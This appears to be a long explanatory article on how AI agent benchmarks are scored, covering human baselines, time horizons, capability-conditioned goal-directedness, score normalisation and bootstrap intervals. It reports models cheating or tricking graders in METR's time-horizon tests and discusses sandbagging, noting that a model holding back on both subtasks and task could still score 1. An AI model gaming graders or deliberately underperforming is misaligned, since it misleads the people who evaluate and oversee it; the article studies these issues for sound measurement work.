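By November 2026 the human baseline could no longer rank the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The best model at the benchmark's release in March had scored 0.50%. The list doesn't give the harness for each entry, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 fits the adapter result, not the standard one. The baseline still separates people from weaker models such as Inkling 2 Small, also from November, which scored 2.55%.

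### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses people to measure how hard a task is instead of how well an agent could do it. It times skilled people on software and research tasks, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes people, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

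This scale has no maximum score of 1, so a model can't hit a ceiling as Astra did. But the measure stops being useful when a model completes most of the longest tasks on which METR has timed people. It also depends on whom METR timed, because someone new to a program may need far longer to repair it than the person who wrote it.

METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol was a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures must give a shorter horizon than counting them as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest for the same model and the same attempts. Horizons of 71 and 270 hours are longer than almost all the tasks with measured human times, so they depend on the shape of the fitted curve.

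The disagreement is about which goal to measure the model against. A model that tricks the grader has failed to do the work, but it may have pursued a passing grade very effectively. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model serves the user's goal should count such attempts as failures. The evaluator should also report them separately, because they are evidence of a competing goal that a single horizon does not show.

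### Reference solutions and expert work

*RE-Bench*, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, was an early test of agents on machine-learning research. Each of its seven tasks came with a working but poor starting solution and a strong reference solution, and the score was

(agent's result − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

An agent that changed nothing scored 0, and one that matched the reference scored 1. Matching the reference was hard even for experts, since only 24% of their eight-hour attempts matched or beat it.

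The comparison with people depended on time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total across several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. These models are long out of date, but "as good as an expert" still has no definite meaning unless the evaluator states how long the expert had.

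The 31 tasks in *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) come from paid consulting projects in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The projects were worth $3.68 million in total. The agent gets the client's original brief and data, and it can question a simulated client, who knows the business but gives no technical advice. The reference is the solution that the real client accepted.

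A hidden program checks whether the agent's solution obeys every constraint. If it doesn't, the agent scores 0 on that task. Otherwise the score is the agent's result divided by the expert's, or the reverse when lower is better, so 1 always means the agent equaled the expert. Wang and colleagues average these scores over all tasks and call the mean "deployment-adjusted quality".

| Model | Valid solutions | Quality of valid solutions | Overall score |
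|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 97.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 100.6% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4% | 100.0% | 77.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.6% | 101.0% | 63.2% |
| Hy3 | 45.2% | 96.9% | 43.8% |

Five of the eleven models did slightly better than the experts when the models' solutions were valid, but none matched the experts overall. Invalid solutions accounted for 11.6 points of Grok 4.6's 13.4-point shortfall. Readers can't use the quality column to rank the models, because each figure covers only the tasks on which that model produced a valid solution.

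The expert scores 1 overall partly because Wang and colleagues chose only tasks with a solution that a client had accepted, so the expert never fails. Another expert given the same brief and allowed only one submission would probably score below 1 too. Acceptance shows that a solution was good enough for the client, not that it was optimal, so an agent could score above 1 and still have a lot of room for improvement.

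### Labelling how good the reference is

When a benchmark mixes strong and weak references, the average score hides the difference. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by stating the evidence behind each reference. It contains twenty text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately odd. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while hard work doesn't. An agent plays each game five or ten times and can learn from earlier attempts. The agent's score is its points as a percentage of the game's reference.

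| Label | Evidence for the reference | Games | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | A solver or a proof | 14 | 60% |
| Partial | A proved value, without a full proof that it is optimal | 2 | 7% |
| Estimated | A search for good play, or a cap on the score | 4 | 33% |

Games with estimated references make up a larger share of the overall score than their number suggests, because Li and colleagues give triple weight to their five hardest games, and three of those have estimated references. If the true maximum in all four estimated games were 10% higher than the reference, an agent that scored 80% on every game would have a true overall score of about 77.6%.

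The "estimated" label also covers two kinds of error. A search may miss the best strategy, which makes the reference too low and the agent's score too high. An upper bound may be higher than any strategy can reach, which makes the reference too high and the agent's score too low. An evaluator who adopts these labels should say which kind of estimate each game uses.

Even an exact reference has information the agent lacks here, because it assumes a player who already knows the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 80.1 for its best attempt at each game but 61.0 over all attempts, and part of that gap is probably due to having to learn the rules.

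The same study shows how much depends on which humans an evaluator chooses. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, with extra pay for the highest scores. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, averaged 81.8 for its best attempts:

| Human reference | Humans' best attempts | Claude Opus 5 relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Best player of each game | 84.3 | 0.97 |
| Top five players of each game | 75.1 | 1.09 |
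| All eligible players | 43.6 | 1.88 |

The best humans beat every agent on peak scores, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but the comparison favours the humans. The best player is the highest scorer among more than twenty people, chosen separately for each game, while the agent's score is an average over three runs. When all attempts count, not just the best, Claude Opus 5 scores 62.3 and the same top players score 53.5.

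### Goal-directedness claims without an optimum

An evaluator can test some claims about goals without knowing the optimal score. Running the same model with and without the goal instruction is informative however far its results are from the optimum. An evaluator can also use raw results to compare two agents on the same tasks, or one agent under two sets of instructions.

One example of someone doing better with the same information, tools and time is enough to show that an agent fell short. The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3 supports such a claim about Astra in the standard harness, apart from the difference in memory. The expert solutions in *OR-License* are weaker evidence for such a claim because the experts could talk to real clients and may have revised their work many times.

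An evaluator can't claim from these references that an agent did everything possible for its goal. An agent can score 1 against people or a reference solution and still fall far short of the best possible result, as Astra's action counts show. Only a proved bound can limit how large that shortfall might be, and many tasks have no useful bound.

Without a planner, the evaluator also can't measure per-action accuracy. An expert's sequence of edits to a program is one of many good ones, so an agent that edits the files in another order hasn't made a mistake. The evaluator can count only obviously wasted actions, such as rerunning a failing command when nothing has changed.

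Comparisons between tasks also become unreliable, because the references may differ in quality. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on a task where the expert reached 60% of the optimum, and 0.7 on a task where the expert reached 95%. The agent reached 54% of the optimum on the first task and about 67% on the second, so it came closer to the optimum on the task where it scored lower.

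## Setting the ceiling at what the agent is able to do

Everitt and colleagues set the ceiling at what the agent under test is able to do, rather than using a planner or other people's results. A model therefore doesn't lose points for being bad at estimating the heights of blocks, but it does lose points if it is good at estimating them and stops measuring too early.

### The definition

For an agent with policy π and ability level c, on a task with return R, goal-directedness is

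GD = (E[R(π)] − E[R(π₀)]) / (max E[R(π′)] − E[R(π₀)]), with the maximum taken over every policy π′ in Πc.

E is the average over attempts, π₀ is the policy that picks actions uniformly at random, and Πc is the set of policies that an agent with ability level c could follow. The maximum is the capability-conditioned ceiling, and the formula is the normalised score with this ceiling in place of the perfect planner.

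A score of 0 still means random performance, and a negative score means worse than random. A score of 1 now means that the agent did as well as its abilities allow. In theory no agent can score above 1, because its own policy is in Πc. A higher score therefore means that the evaluator underestimated the agent's abilities, or that the agent was lucky in a small sample.

Nobody can observe Πc directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate the ceiling by splitting a task into subtasks, testing the model on each one separately, and simulating what it would achieve on the whole task if it did every subtask as well as it did in those tests.

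### Simulating the ceiling with three blocks

The information-gathering task is the two-block tower task from the discussion of random baselines, with every block height from 5 to 10 cm equally likely. Measuring a block returns its height plus noise with a standard deviation of 10% of that height, so a reading of a 7.5 cm block is typically off by about 0.75 cm. The prompt states that readings may be noisy, that repeating them helps, and that the agent can take as many as it likes.

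The evaluator first gives the model a separate height-estimation task. The model measures one block as often as it likes and states the height, and the evaluator records the error. The simulation then repeats these steps 10,000 times:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's attempts at the tower task.
2. For each block, draw one of the recorded errors at random and add it to the true height.
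3. Pick the two blocks with the largest estimated heights.
4. Record the true combined height of those two blocks.

The average of the recorded heights is the ceiling.

A commenter on *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, wondered how this could work with only one subtask. It works because the simulation assumes that the model compares its estimates and stacks the blocks without mistakes. If a model dropped a block or stacked the wrong one, its score would fall as if it had made too little effort.

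With three blocks, the random floor is 15.0 cm and perfect choice gives 16.25 cm. Suppose a hypothetical agent's towers average 15.9 cm and its simulated ceiling is 16.1 cm. Its goal-directedness is (15.9 − 15.0) / (16.1 − 15.0) = 0.82. With perfect choice as the ceiling, it would score (15.9 − 15.0) / (16.25 − 15.0) = 0.72. The agent falls 0.35 cm short of perfect choice, and the method attributes 0.15 cm of that to limited ability and 0.20 cm to ability it didn't use.

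### How much effort the tower task needs

A model can skip most of the measuring in this task and still score well. The table shows the average result for an agent that takes a fixed number of readings of each of three blocks, averages them and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest:

| Readings per block | Average tower | Score against perfect choice |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 15.00 cm | 0 |
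| 1 | 16.13 cm | 0.90 |
| 5 | 16.22 cm | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 16.25 cm | 1 |

One reading is usually enough because a mistake is likely only when two blocks are nearly the same height, and then it loses little height. This remains largely true with more blocks. With five, perfect choice gives 17.5 cm and one reading of each block gives about 17.23 cm, a score of 0.89.

An agent that takes five readings per block in the separate estimation task but only one in the tower task would therefore still score above 0.9, despite measuring 80% less. Everitt and colleagues emphasise that most models fall short of full goal-directedness, while *GDM paper* calls the test mostly saturated and gives rough scores of over 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and over 70% for GPT-4. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent can score 0.95 on the tower task despite a large drop in effort.

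### A model that holds back on the subtasks

The method treats performance on a subtask as a measure of ability, so a model that makes little effort on the subtask lowers its own ceiling. Suppose one agent takes five readings when it only has to estimate a height, and another takes one. Both take one reading per block in the tower task and build equally tall towers on average. The first scores a little over 0.9 and the second scores 1, because the second made equally little effort in both tasks.

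Everitt and colleagues explicitly assume that small subtasks require less goal-directedness than the whole task. They argue that the results support this, since otherwise every model would be fully goal-directed or the length of the text would explain the drop. That argument shows that models try harder on the subtasks than on the whole task, but not that they make a full effort on the subtasks. There is reason to doubt that they do, because in the sample transcripts of the estimation task the models stop after three or five readings, even though they can take as many as they want without penalty.

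The paper also uses the number of readings a model takes in the estimation task as a second measure of goal-directedness, modelled on psychological tests that record how long a person keeps going for shrinking rewards. Taking readings therefore counts as effort in one measure and as ability in the other. If models differ in how hard they try to estimate a height, their estimation errors reflect effort as well as ability.

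Holding back on a subtask biases the score only upward, because it makes the ceiling too low. A score of 0.8 is therefore good evidence of unused ability if the other assumptions hold. A score of 1 shows only that the model did as well on the large task as its results on the small ones predicted.

An evaluator could reduce the problem by pushing for the best possible performance on the subtasks, for example by requiring twenty readings per block. But that would change what the ceiling means, because a model that can average twenty readings when told to may not think of taking twenty on its own. The evaluator would have to decide whether thinking of it is part of the ability.

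### Four tasks and eight models

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted each task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. All eight models are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current agents.

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks used for the ceiling |
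|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from noisy readings | Estimate heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | List arrangements, evaluate them, select the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The same three, plus building |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

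Dividing the blocks is NP-complete, so no known method solves large cases quickly, but the cases here are small, with 3 possible arrangements of three blocks and 15 of five. To simulate the ceiling, the program draws as many random arrangements as the model listed, adds the model's evaluation errors, picks the arrangement that looks best and then applies the model's selection errors. In the two tasks that involve building, the program also moves blocks to the wrong tower as often as the model did when building was its only task. To make building harder, the software replaces one action in five with a random one and inserts an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt into one reply in five.

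Several models were fully goal-directed on the cognitive-effort task. The clearest shortfalls were in the two tasks that require measuring, where every model cut back on readings. In one attempt at the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, the maximum block height, though the prompt didn't state this limit.

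The drop in readings doesn't prove that the model wasted ability, because ranking blocks takes less precision than estimating their heights. In another attempt, the same model measured four blocks once each, took three more readings of each of the two that seemed tallest, and built the best possible tower. It averaged 2.5 readings per block, and more readings of the short blocks would not have improved the tower. The simulated ceiling doesn't include this strategy because it assumes the same accuracy for every block, so an agent that uses the strategy could score above 1. The tower heights are therefore better evidence of unused ability than the number of readings.

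GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models on the plan-and-execute task. Because their ceiling was higher, they got lower goal-directedness scores than the other models for similar results. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the plan-and-execute task but scored very high, because they had made similar mistakes when building was the whole task.

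The paper is inconsistent about how far the best models fell short. The caption of its main chart states that no model was fully goal-directed on the information-gathering and combined tasks. The text makes the weaker claim that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored too close to 1 to be certain that they fell short.

### Is it a stable trait?

The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks, and Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model. Some of the agreement arises because the tasks share subtasks. The same recorded height errors are used to calculate two of the ceilings, and the same results for listing arrangements are used for three. A model with an unusually low ceiling on one subtask would therefore look goal-directed in several tasks.

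Models that took more readings in the estimation task also tended to have higher main scores. This agreement is more impressive because taking many readings raises a model's own ceiling, which should lower its main score. The pattern holds for the median number of readings, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but is much weaker for the mean because some of the weaker models get stuck repeating the same measurement.

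In a further test, the model builds a tower of 15 blocks, the wind knocks it down partway through, and the model can start again or stop. The order matched again, except for the three Gemini models, a large exception among eight. Stopping may also be a reasonable judgement, because the model is told after the collapse that strong winds make building very difficult and that it can stop. In one transcript, an older GPT-4 model stopped because it concluded that a tower might not be feasible, which could reflect a belief about the wind rather than a weak commitment to the goal.

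### Unfinished attempts and missing models

Everitt and colleagues excluded attempts in which a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. They report that this happened occasionally with the smaller models and rarely with the larger ones, but don't give counts.

Excluding even a few attempts can change a score. Suppose the invented agent with the 15.9 cm average finished 24 of its 30 attempts. Leaving out the other six gives a score of 0.82. Counting them as no better than random choice gives 0.65, and counting them as towers of zero height gives −2.1. The last score is absurd, which is a good reason not to use it, but leaving attempts out isn't neutral either, because giving up or drifting off task is behaviour that a test of goal-directedness should detect. The evaluator should at least publish the number of unfinished attempts next to the score. Leaving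 out unfinished subtasks is also a problem, because it overstates the model's ability and so raises the ceiling.

The experiment also left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Everitt and colleagues tried some, but the models often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the results may not apply to them. Longer reasoning could improve performance on the subtasks and the whole task by different amounts, so the score could rise or fall.

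### When the parts do not add up

A model can be good at every subtask and still score low because it plans poorly and doesn't know how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this but say that, in the logs, the models almost always had the right approach, such as measuring the blocks before thinking about how to stack them. In the two-tower tasks, though, some models needed a hint in the prompt that their first arrangement might not be the best.

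Other evidence suggests that the problem is common. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language model agents fail, concludes that agents competent at sub-skills do not reliably succeed at the whole task. They often fail it even when they make most individual tool calls correctly. Some of these failures occur because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, however hard it tries. The simulation accounts for accumulated errors by applying the model's recorded mistakes at every stage, but it leaves out skills that only the whole task requires, such as remembering an earlier estimate or noticing that a plan has gone wrong.

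To check whether the longer text caused the drop, Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, asking for each block's height and then for the towers. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, although the text was at least as long. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the main exception and did worse in long conversations on the combined task with four or more blocks.

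This makes text length an unlikely main cause, at least for the other Gemini models. But taking the model through the task step by step also does the planning for it and makes each height an explicit goal. The improvement is consistent with both an earlier unwillingness to measure carefully and trouble managing several steps at once. A better test would give the model the full written plan at the start and let it carry out the plan alone. If its performance stayed low, poor planning would be a less likely explanation.

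### Competing habits and encouraging prompts

A model may also stop measuring because it was trained to be brief. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that developers penalised long answers and that models tend to write too little even when users ask for more. Everitt and colleagues accept that a trained preference for finishing quickly could conflict directly with measuring precisely. They reply that people and animals also weigh a given goal against background goals such as saving energy, and that how strongly a model pursues the given goal is still worth measuring. This is reasonable as long as nobody reads a low score as a general lack of goals.

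If models hold back effort, encouragement should improve their performance. Everitt and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash in the information-gathering task. Adding "Really go for it" to the instructions raised its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it, especially with five blocks. According to the paper, the encouraged model still fell far short of its ceiling, which is hard to reconcile with the statement elsewhere that this model was too close to full goal-directedness to tell whether it fell short.

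In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry with a wider range of prompts. They gave five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, a varied set of tasks preceded by short motivating or demotivating statements. Statements that the task was meaningless or futile reduced effort and performance in every model, as judged by a language model. Promises of money, threats and appeals to purpose had mixed effects.

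The asymmetry could mean that models already work near their limit under a neutral prompt, or that they fall short because of something encouragement doesn't affect, such as poor planning. The demotivating prompts are weaker evidence than they seem, because one of them tells the model that there is "no point in trying hard", and a model that then tries less may be following what it takes to be an instruction.

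### A related measure for newer models

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, also compare what models do in a long task with what their separately measured abilities would predict. They tested fifteen models on the banking tasks of τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service test tau-bench. For each model, they collected benchmark scores for seven abilities, such as reasoning and finding relevant information. An automated process then graded seven aspects of the model's conduct, including planning, choice of actions and recovery from errors, in 96 or 97 banking conversations.

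Guo and colleagues predict the overall conduct score from the benchmark scores, using a statistical model fitted only to language models from other families. They call the observed score minus the prediction the "capability realization gap".

| Model | Observed | Predicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.7 | 62.7 | +8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.8 | 66.5 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.1 | 68.3 | −3.2 |
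| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8 | 68.5 | −13.7 |

This avoids splitting a task into parts and simulating how they combine. But the prediction is an average from other models, not a ceiling. If every model used only half its ability, the gaps would still centre near zero. Positive gaps are therefore normal here, while a score above 1 in the block tasks suggests an error or luck.

The prediction is also off by 4.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 for guessing the mean of the other models, so most gaps are too small to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap is harder to dismiss because it is three times the average error. When Guo and colleagues restarted three models from the same points in a conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro also broke the bank's rules most often, even when prompted to check them. It may have been careless, or it may lack some ability that the seven benchmarks don't measure.

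### When competence should count

Using the agent's own ceiling separates goal-directedness from competence. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024) instead count both intention and competence as parts of goal-directedness in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, an interim report that Everitt and colleagues cite. They give competence more weight because an agent that cannot carry out a harmful goal poses less danger.

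In Arike and colleagues' simulated business decisions, GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per attempt, mostly by exceeding its budget, while GPT-4o made fewer than one. They therefore rate GPT-3.5 Turbo as less goal-directed. If the ceiling were instead set by its own abilities, GPT-3.5 Turbo would not be marked down for those errors, provided it also made them when budgeting was its only task. A ceiling of perfect performance is more useful for judging how much harm an agent could do, because the harm depends on how well the agent performs, regardless of how much of its ability it uses.

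A ceiling based on the agent's own abilities is useful for checking whether a model is doing its best on a test. *GDM paper* suggests using it to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. A model that sandbags on a large task but not on its subtasks would get a suspiciously low score. But a model that sandbags on both would lower its ceiling as well as its performance, so it could still score 1.

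## Turning returns into a score

Suppose an agent reaches the far corner of the three-by-three grid in 60% of its attempts. Even with the ceiling fixed at 100%, its normalised score depends on the floor. The floors calculated earlier for a random walker give three different answers:

| Steps allowed | Random policy | Floor | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All four moves | 8.4% | (60 − 8.4) / (100 − 8.4) | 56% |
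| 6 | Legal moves only | 22.2% | (60 − 22.2) / (100 − 22.2) | 49% |
| 20 | All four moves | 50.5% | (60 − 50.5) / (100 − 50.5) | 19% |

The first two rows can describe exactly the same attempts. The score falls by seven points only because the evaluator chose a random policy that avoids the edges. The third row must describe a weaker agent, since it failed 40% of the time even with twenty steps. Its low score reflects both a higher random baseline and worse navigation.

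A score of 56% means that the agent does as well as a mixture that uses the planner in 56% of attempts and the random policy in the other 44%. Both succeed about 60% of the time, though the agent may behave nothing like the mixture.

Normalising never changes the order of two agents on a single task, because it subtracts the same number from both results and divides both by the same positive number. It can change the order when an evaluator averages over several tasks.

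### How averaging can reverse a ranking

Two invented agents attempt two tasks:

| | Floor | Ceiling | A, raw | B, raw | A, normalised | B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task one | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Task two | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mean | | | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

A leads on raw results, but normalising them puts B ahead. Dividing by the gap between ceiling and floor makes each raw point on task two count nine times as much as a point on task one, so B's lead of 0.06 on task two outweighs A's lead of 0.20 on task one.

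Both rankings are valid. The raw means are better for choosing an agent that will face equal numbers of both tasks and needs to succeed as often as possible. The normalised means are better for measuring how much of the gap between random and optimal play an agent covers on a typical task. If all tasks use the same unit, an evaluator can also add up the results across tasks before dividing. A then scores (1.52 − 0.80) / (1.80 − 0.80) = 0.72 and B scores 0.58, which is the same order as the raw means.

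Confirming B's normalised lead also takes far more data than confirming A's raw lead. With 25 attempts per agent, the difference between their success rates on task two has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, or 1.2 on the normalised scale. The evaluator would need about 1,000 attempts by each agent on each task to show clearly that B's lead of 0.19 was more than luck.

### When the floor and ceiling are close together

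A small gap between the floor and ceiling also magnifies errors in measuring either one. If the measured floor is too high by e, the score of an agent whose true score is x falls by about (1 − x)e / (ceiling − floor). If the measured ceiling is too high by e, the score falls by about xe / (ceiling − floor). Weak agents' scores are therefore most sensitive to errors in the floor, and strong agents' scores to errors in the ceiling.

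If the evaluator estimates the floor of task two from 100 random attempts, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. An estimate of 0.74 instead of 0.70 would change A's score from 0.20 to −0.33, and A would look worse than chance. With 10,000 random attempts, the standard error falls to about half a percentage point.

An early version of this problem arose when *The Arcade Learning Environment* tried scaling Atari scores by a random player's results alone. The random player scores close to 0 in *Freeway*, so programs that scored 10 to 20 points got normalised scores in the thousands, while no program got a normalised score above 1 in *Asteroids*.

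The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any score outside a chosen range with the nearest endpoint. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test in which language model agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs, clips each task's score to between −1 and 1 so that tasks with a small gap don't dominate the average. It also reports the share of tasks on which the agent beat the baseline, which doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

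Clipping changes only scores below 0 or above 1, so it would leave the ranking of A and B reversed, because all four of their scores are already within that range. Clipping at 0 also rewards luck. On a task with a floor of 50% and a ceiling of 100%, a random agent scored on batches of 25 attempts would average about 0.08 instead of 0, because its lucky batches would keep their positive scores while its unlucky ones would be raised to 0. Clipping at 0 also hides agents that do worse than chance, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to examine. Clipping at 1 hides evidence that the planner is not optimal.

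If the supposed ceiling is below the floor, the formula ranks agents in reverse order. With a floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.45, an agent with 0.60 scores −2 and one with 0.40 scores +2. Clipping can't fix this, and Deb and Krishnan were right to exclude the one seed where it happened. A negative floor is harmless. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a random score of −289 and an optimal score of 10,574 for a simulated running robot, and the formula works normally with the resulting gap of 10,863.

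### Human records and the choice of average on Atari

Atari research shows how much these choices can matter. Toromanoff and colleagues rescored Rainbow against human world records. They also scored the records on the usual human-normalized scale, where the median record was about 4,400%, compared with a median of about 200% for Rainbow.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists both human references next to the results of its program, Dreamer. The last two columns here apply the normalisation formula to two of the games:

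| Game | Random | Usual human score | Record | Dreamer | Against usual human | Against record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 228 | 7,128 | 251,916 | 10,977 | 156% | 4% |
| *Breakout* | 2 | 30 | 864 | 384 | 1,364% | 44% |

The usual human player beat random play by only 28 points in *Breakout*, so that game adds almost nine times as much to Dreamer's average as *Alien* does. Across all the games, Dreamer averages 3,381% of the usual human score and 74% of the record. Capping each game's score at the record lowers the 74% to 38%, so almost half of it came from the amount by which Dreamer beat the record in some games.

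*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced an earlier version of Dreamer, recommends this capped average because a few very high scores can't dominate it. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, kept records out of their main results because the record holders played for much longer than the programs do. Researchers have not agreed to use records as the reference, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still sets 1 at an ordinary human reference.

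Agarwal and colleagues were more concerned with how researchers average scores and how few runs they use. Each of these common summaries can mislead:

- The mean can depend on a single task. Two of the programs they compared had normalised scores above 50 on the game *James Bond*, which alone adds more than 0.9 to an average over 55 games.
- The median ignores how bad the worst results are. A program can score 0 on almost half the games without lowering it.
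- The interquartile mean, which they recommend, drops the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest. It varies less than the median when there are few runs.
- The optimality gap is the average shortfall below 1, with every score above 1 counted as 1.

The ranking of the programs changed with the choice of summary. The interquartile mean can hide failures of goal-directedness. An agent that plays perfectly on 80% of tasks and abandons the other 20% has an interquartile mean of 1, the same as an agent that plays perfectly on every task. Its optimality gap of 0.2 does reflect the abandoned tasks. Evaluators should therefore also report the optimality gap or the full distribution of scores.

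To study the effect of luck, Agarwal and colleagues trained five programs 100 times each on 26 games and repeatedly drew small samples from the results. Most published comparisons used three or five runs, but it took about 50 to 100 runs for the uncertainty in the median to become small. They also found that the published score for one program, CURL, was its best result from ten evaluations during training, while the scores for its rivals were their final results. When they scored an older program, DER, the same way as CURL, its score was far higher than CURL's published one.

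### A paired bootstrap over shared seeds

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from existing results. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends it for most comparisons but warns that it needs more data than some other methods to give narrow intervals.

When two agents attempt the same seeds, and so face the same maze layouts, the evaluator should keep their results together. The procedure is:

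1. Run both agents and both references on the same n seeds of each task. Run the random policy many times per seed.
2. For each task, draw n seeds with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. For each seed drawn, take the results of both agents and both references.
3. Recalculate the floor, the ceiling and both normalised scores for each task, then average over tasks and subtract one agent's score from the other's.
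4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Resampling the baselines along with the agents includes the baselines' uncertainty in the result. If the optimal planner's return is at or below the random baseline's in some samples, the gap between them is too small for a normalised score, and the evaluator should report the raw difference in returns.

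Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 100 mazes. A solves 60 and B solves 50. Both solve 48, so A alone solves 12 and B alone solves two. The paired interval for A's lead is about 3 to 17 percentage points, so A is probably better. Treating the two sets of attempts as unrelated gives an interval of −4 to 24 points, which includes zero and so would not settle which agent is better. Pairing narrows the interval because the agents mostly fail on the same hard mazes.

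Agarwal and colleagues give the same advice for a different reason. The separate intervals of two programs can overlap even when one is clearly better, so they calculate an interval for the difference. However, when they trained the same program twice with the same 100 seeds, the scores were only weakly correlated, partly because GPU computations are not fully repeatable. Pairing helps only if the seed fixes something that affects both agents, such as a maze layout.

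A bootstrap resamples only the observed outcomes, so if an agent fails all 25 attempts, every resample has a success rate of 0 and the interval has no width. But an agent with an 11% success rate would still fail all 25 attempts about 5% of the time.

The evaluator must also decide whether to resample seeds or tasks. The result might change with new layouts of the same tasks, which resampling seeds measures, or with different tasks, which resampling tasks measures. The uncertainty from resampling tasks was much larger in Agarwal and colleagues' results.

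### What a score means in Agentick

Berseth's *Agentick* has 37 tasks at four levels of difficulty, with 25 fixed seeds for each combination, so a full test takes 3,700 attempts. According to Agentick's launch post, a coding language model wrote the solvers whose performance counts as a score of 1 and refined them over several rounds. Some solvers are not optimal, especially in tasks where other characters move randomly. An agent can therefore score above 1, although according to Agentick's *Leaderboard* page, scores are clipped to between 0 and 1.

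The tasks fall into six categories, and these are the results of five agents (the number of tasks is in brackets):

| Agent | Navigation (8) | Planning (9) | Reasoning (8) | Memory (4) | Generalisation (3) | Multi-agent (5) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on solver moves | 0.568 | 0.557 | 0.445 | 0.413 | 0.350 | 0.348 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.456 | 0.334 | 0.131 | 0.348 | 0.437 | 0.150 | 0.309 |
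| PPO, long training | 0.250 | 0.402 | 0.191 | 0.283 | 0.163 | 0.432 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained, with reasoning | 0.223 | 0.313 | 0.124 | 0.248 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| PPO, short training | 0.193 | 0.300 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.130 | 0.352 | 0.226 |

PPO is a reinforcement learning method that trains a separate program from scratch for each task and difficulty. Berseth tested only the cheaper commercial models, so the top score of 0.447 is not the limit of what language models can do.

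The overall scores equal the plain average of the six category scores, which gives each generalisation task three times the weight of a planning task. The *Leaderboard* page instead describes an average over all combinations of task and difficulty. That rule would raise the top score to about 0.475 and move the briefly trained PPO (0.231) ahead of the untrained Qwen (0.223), but these two are too close for either order to mean much.

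Berseth gives a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.52 for the top score and says it was calculated over the 25 attempts at each task and difficulty. If single attempts score between 0 and 1, resampling them can't give an interval that extends more than about 0.02 on either side. The published interval extends 0.07 on either side, roughly what resampling the tasks would give. It therefore probably reflects the choice of tasks more than random variation between seeds.

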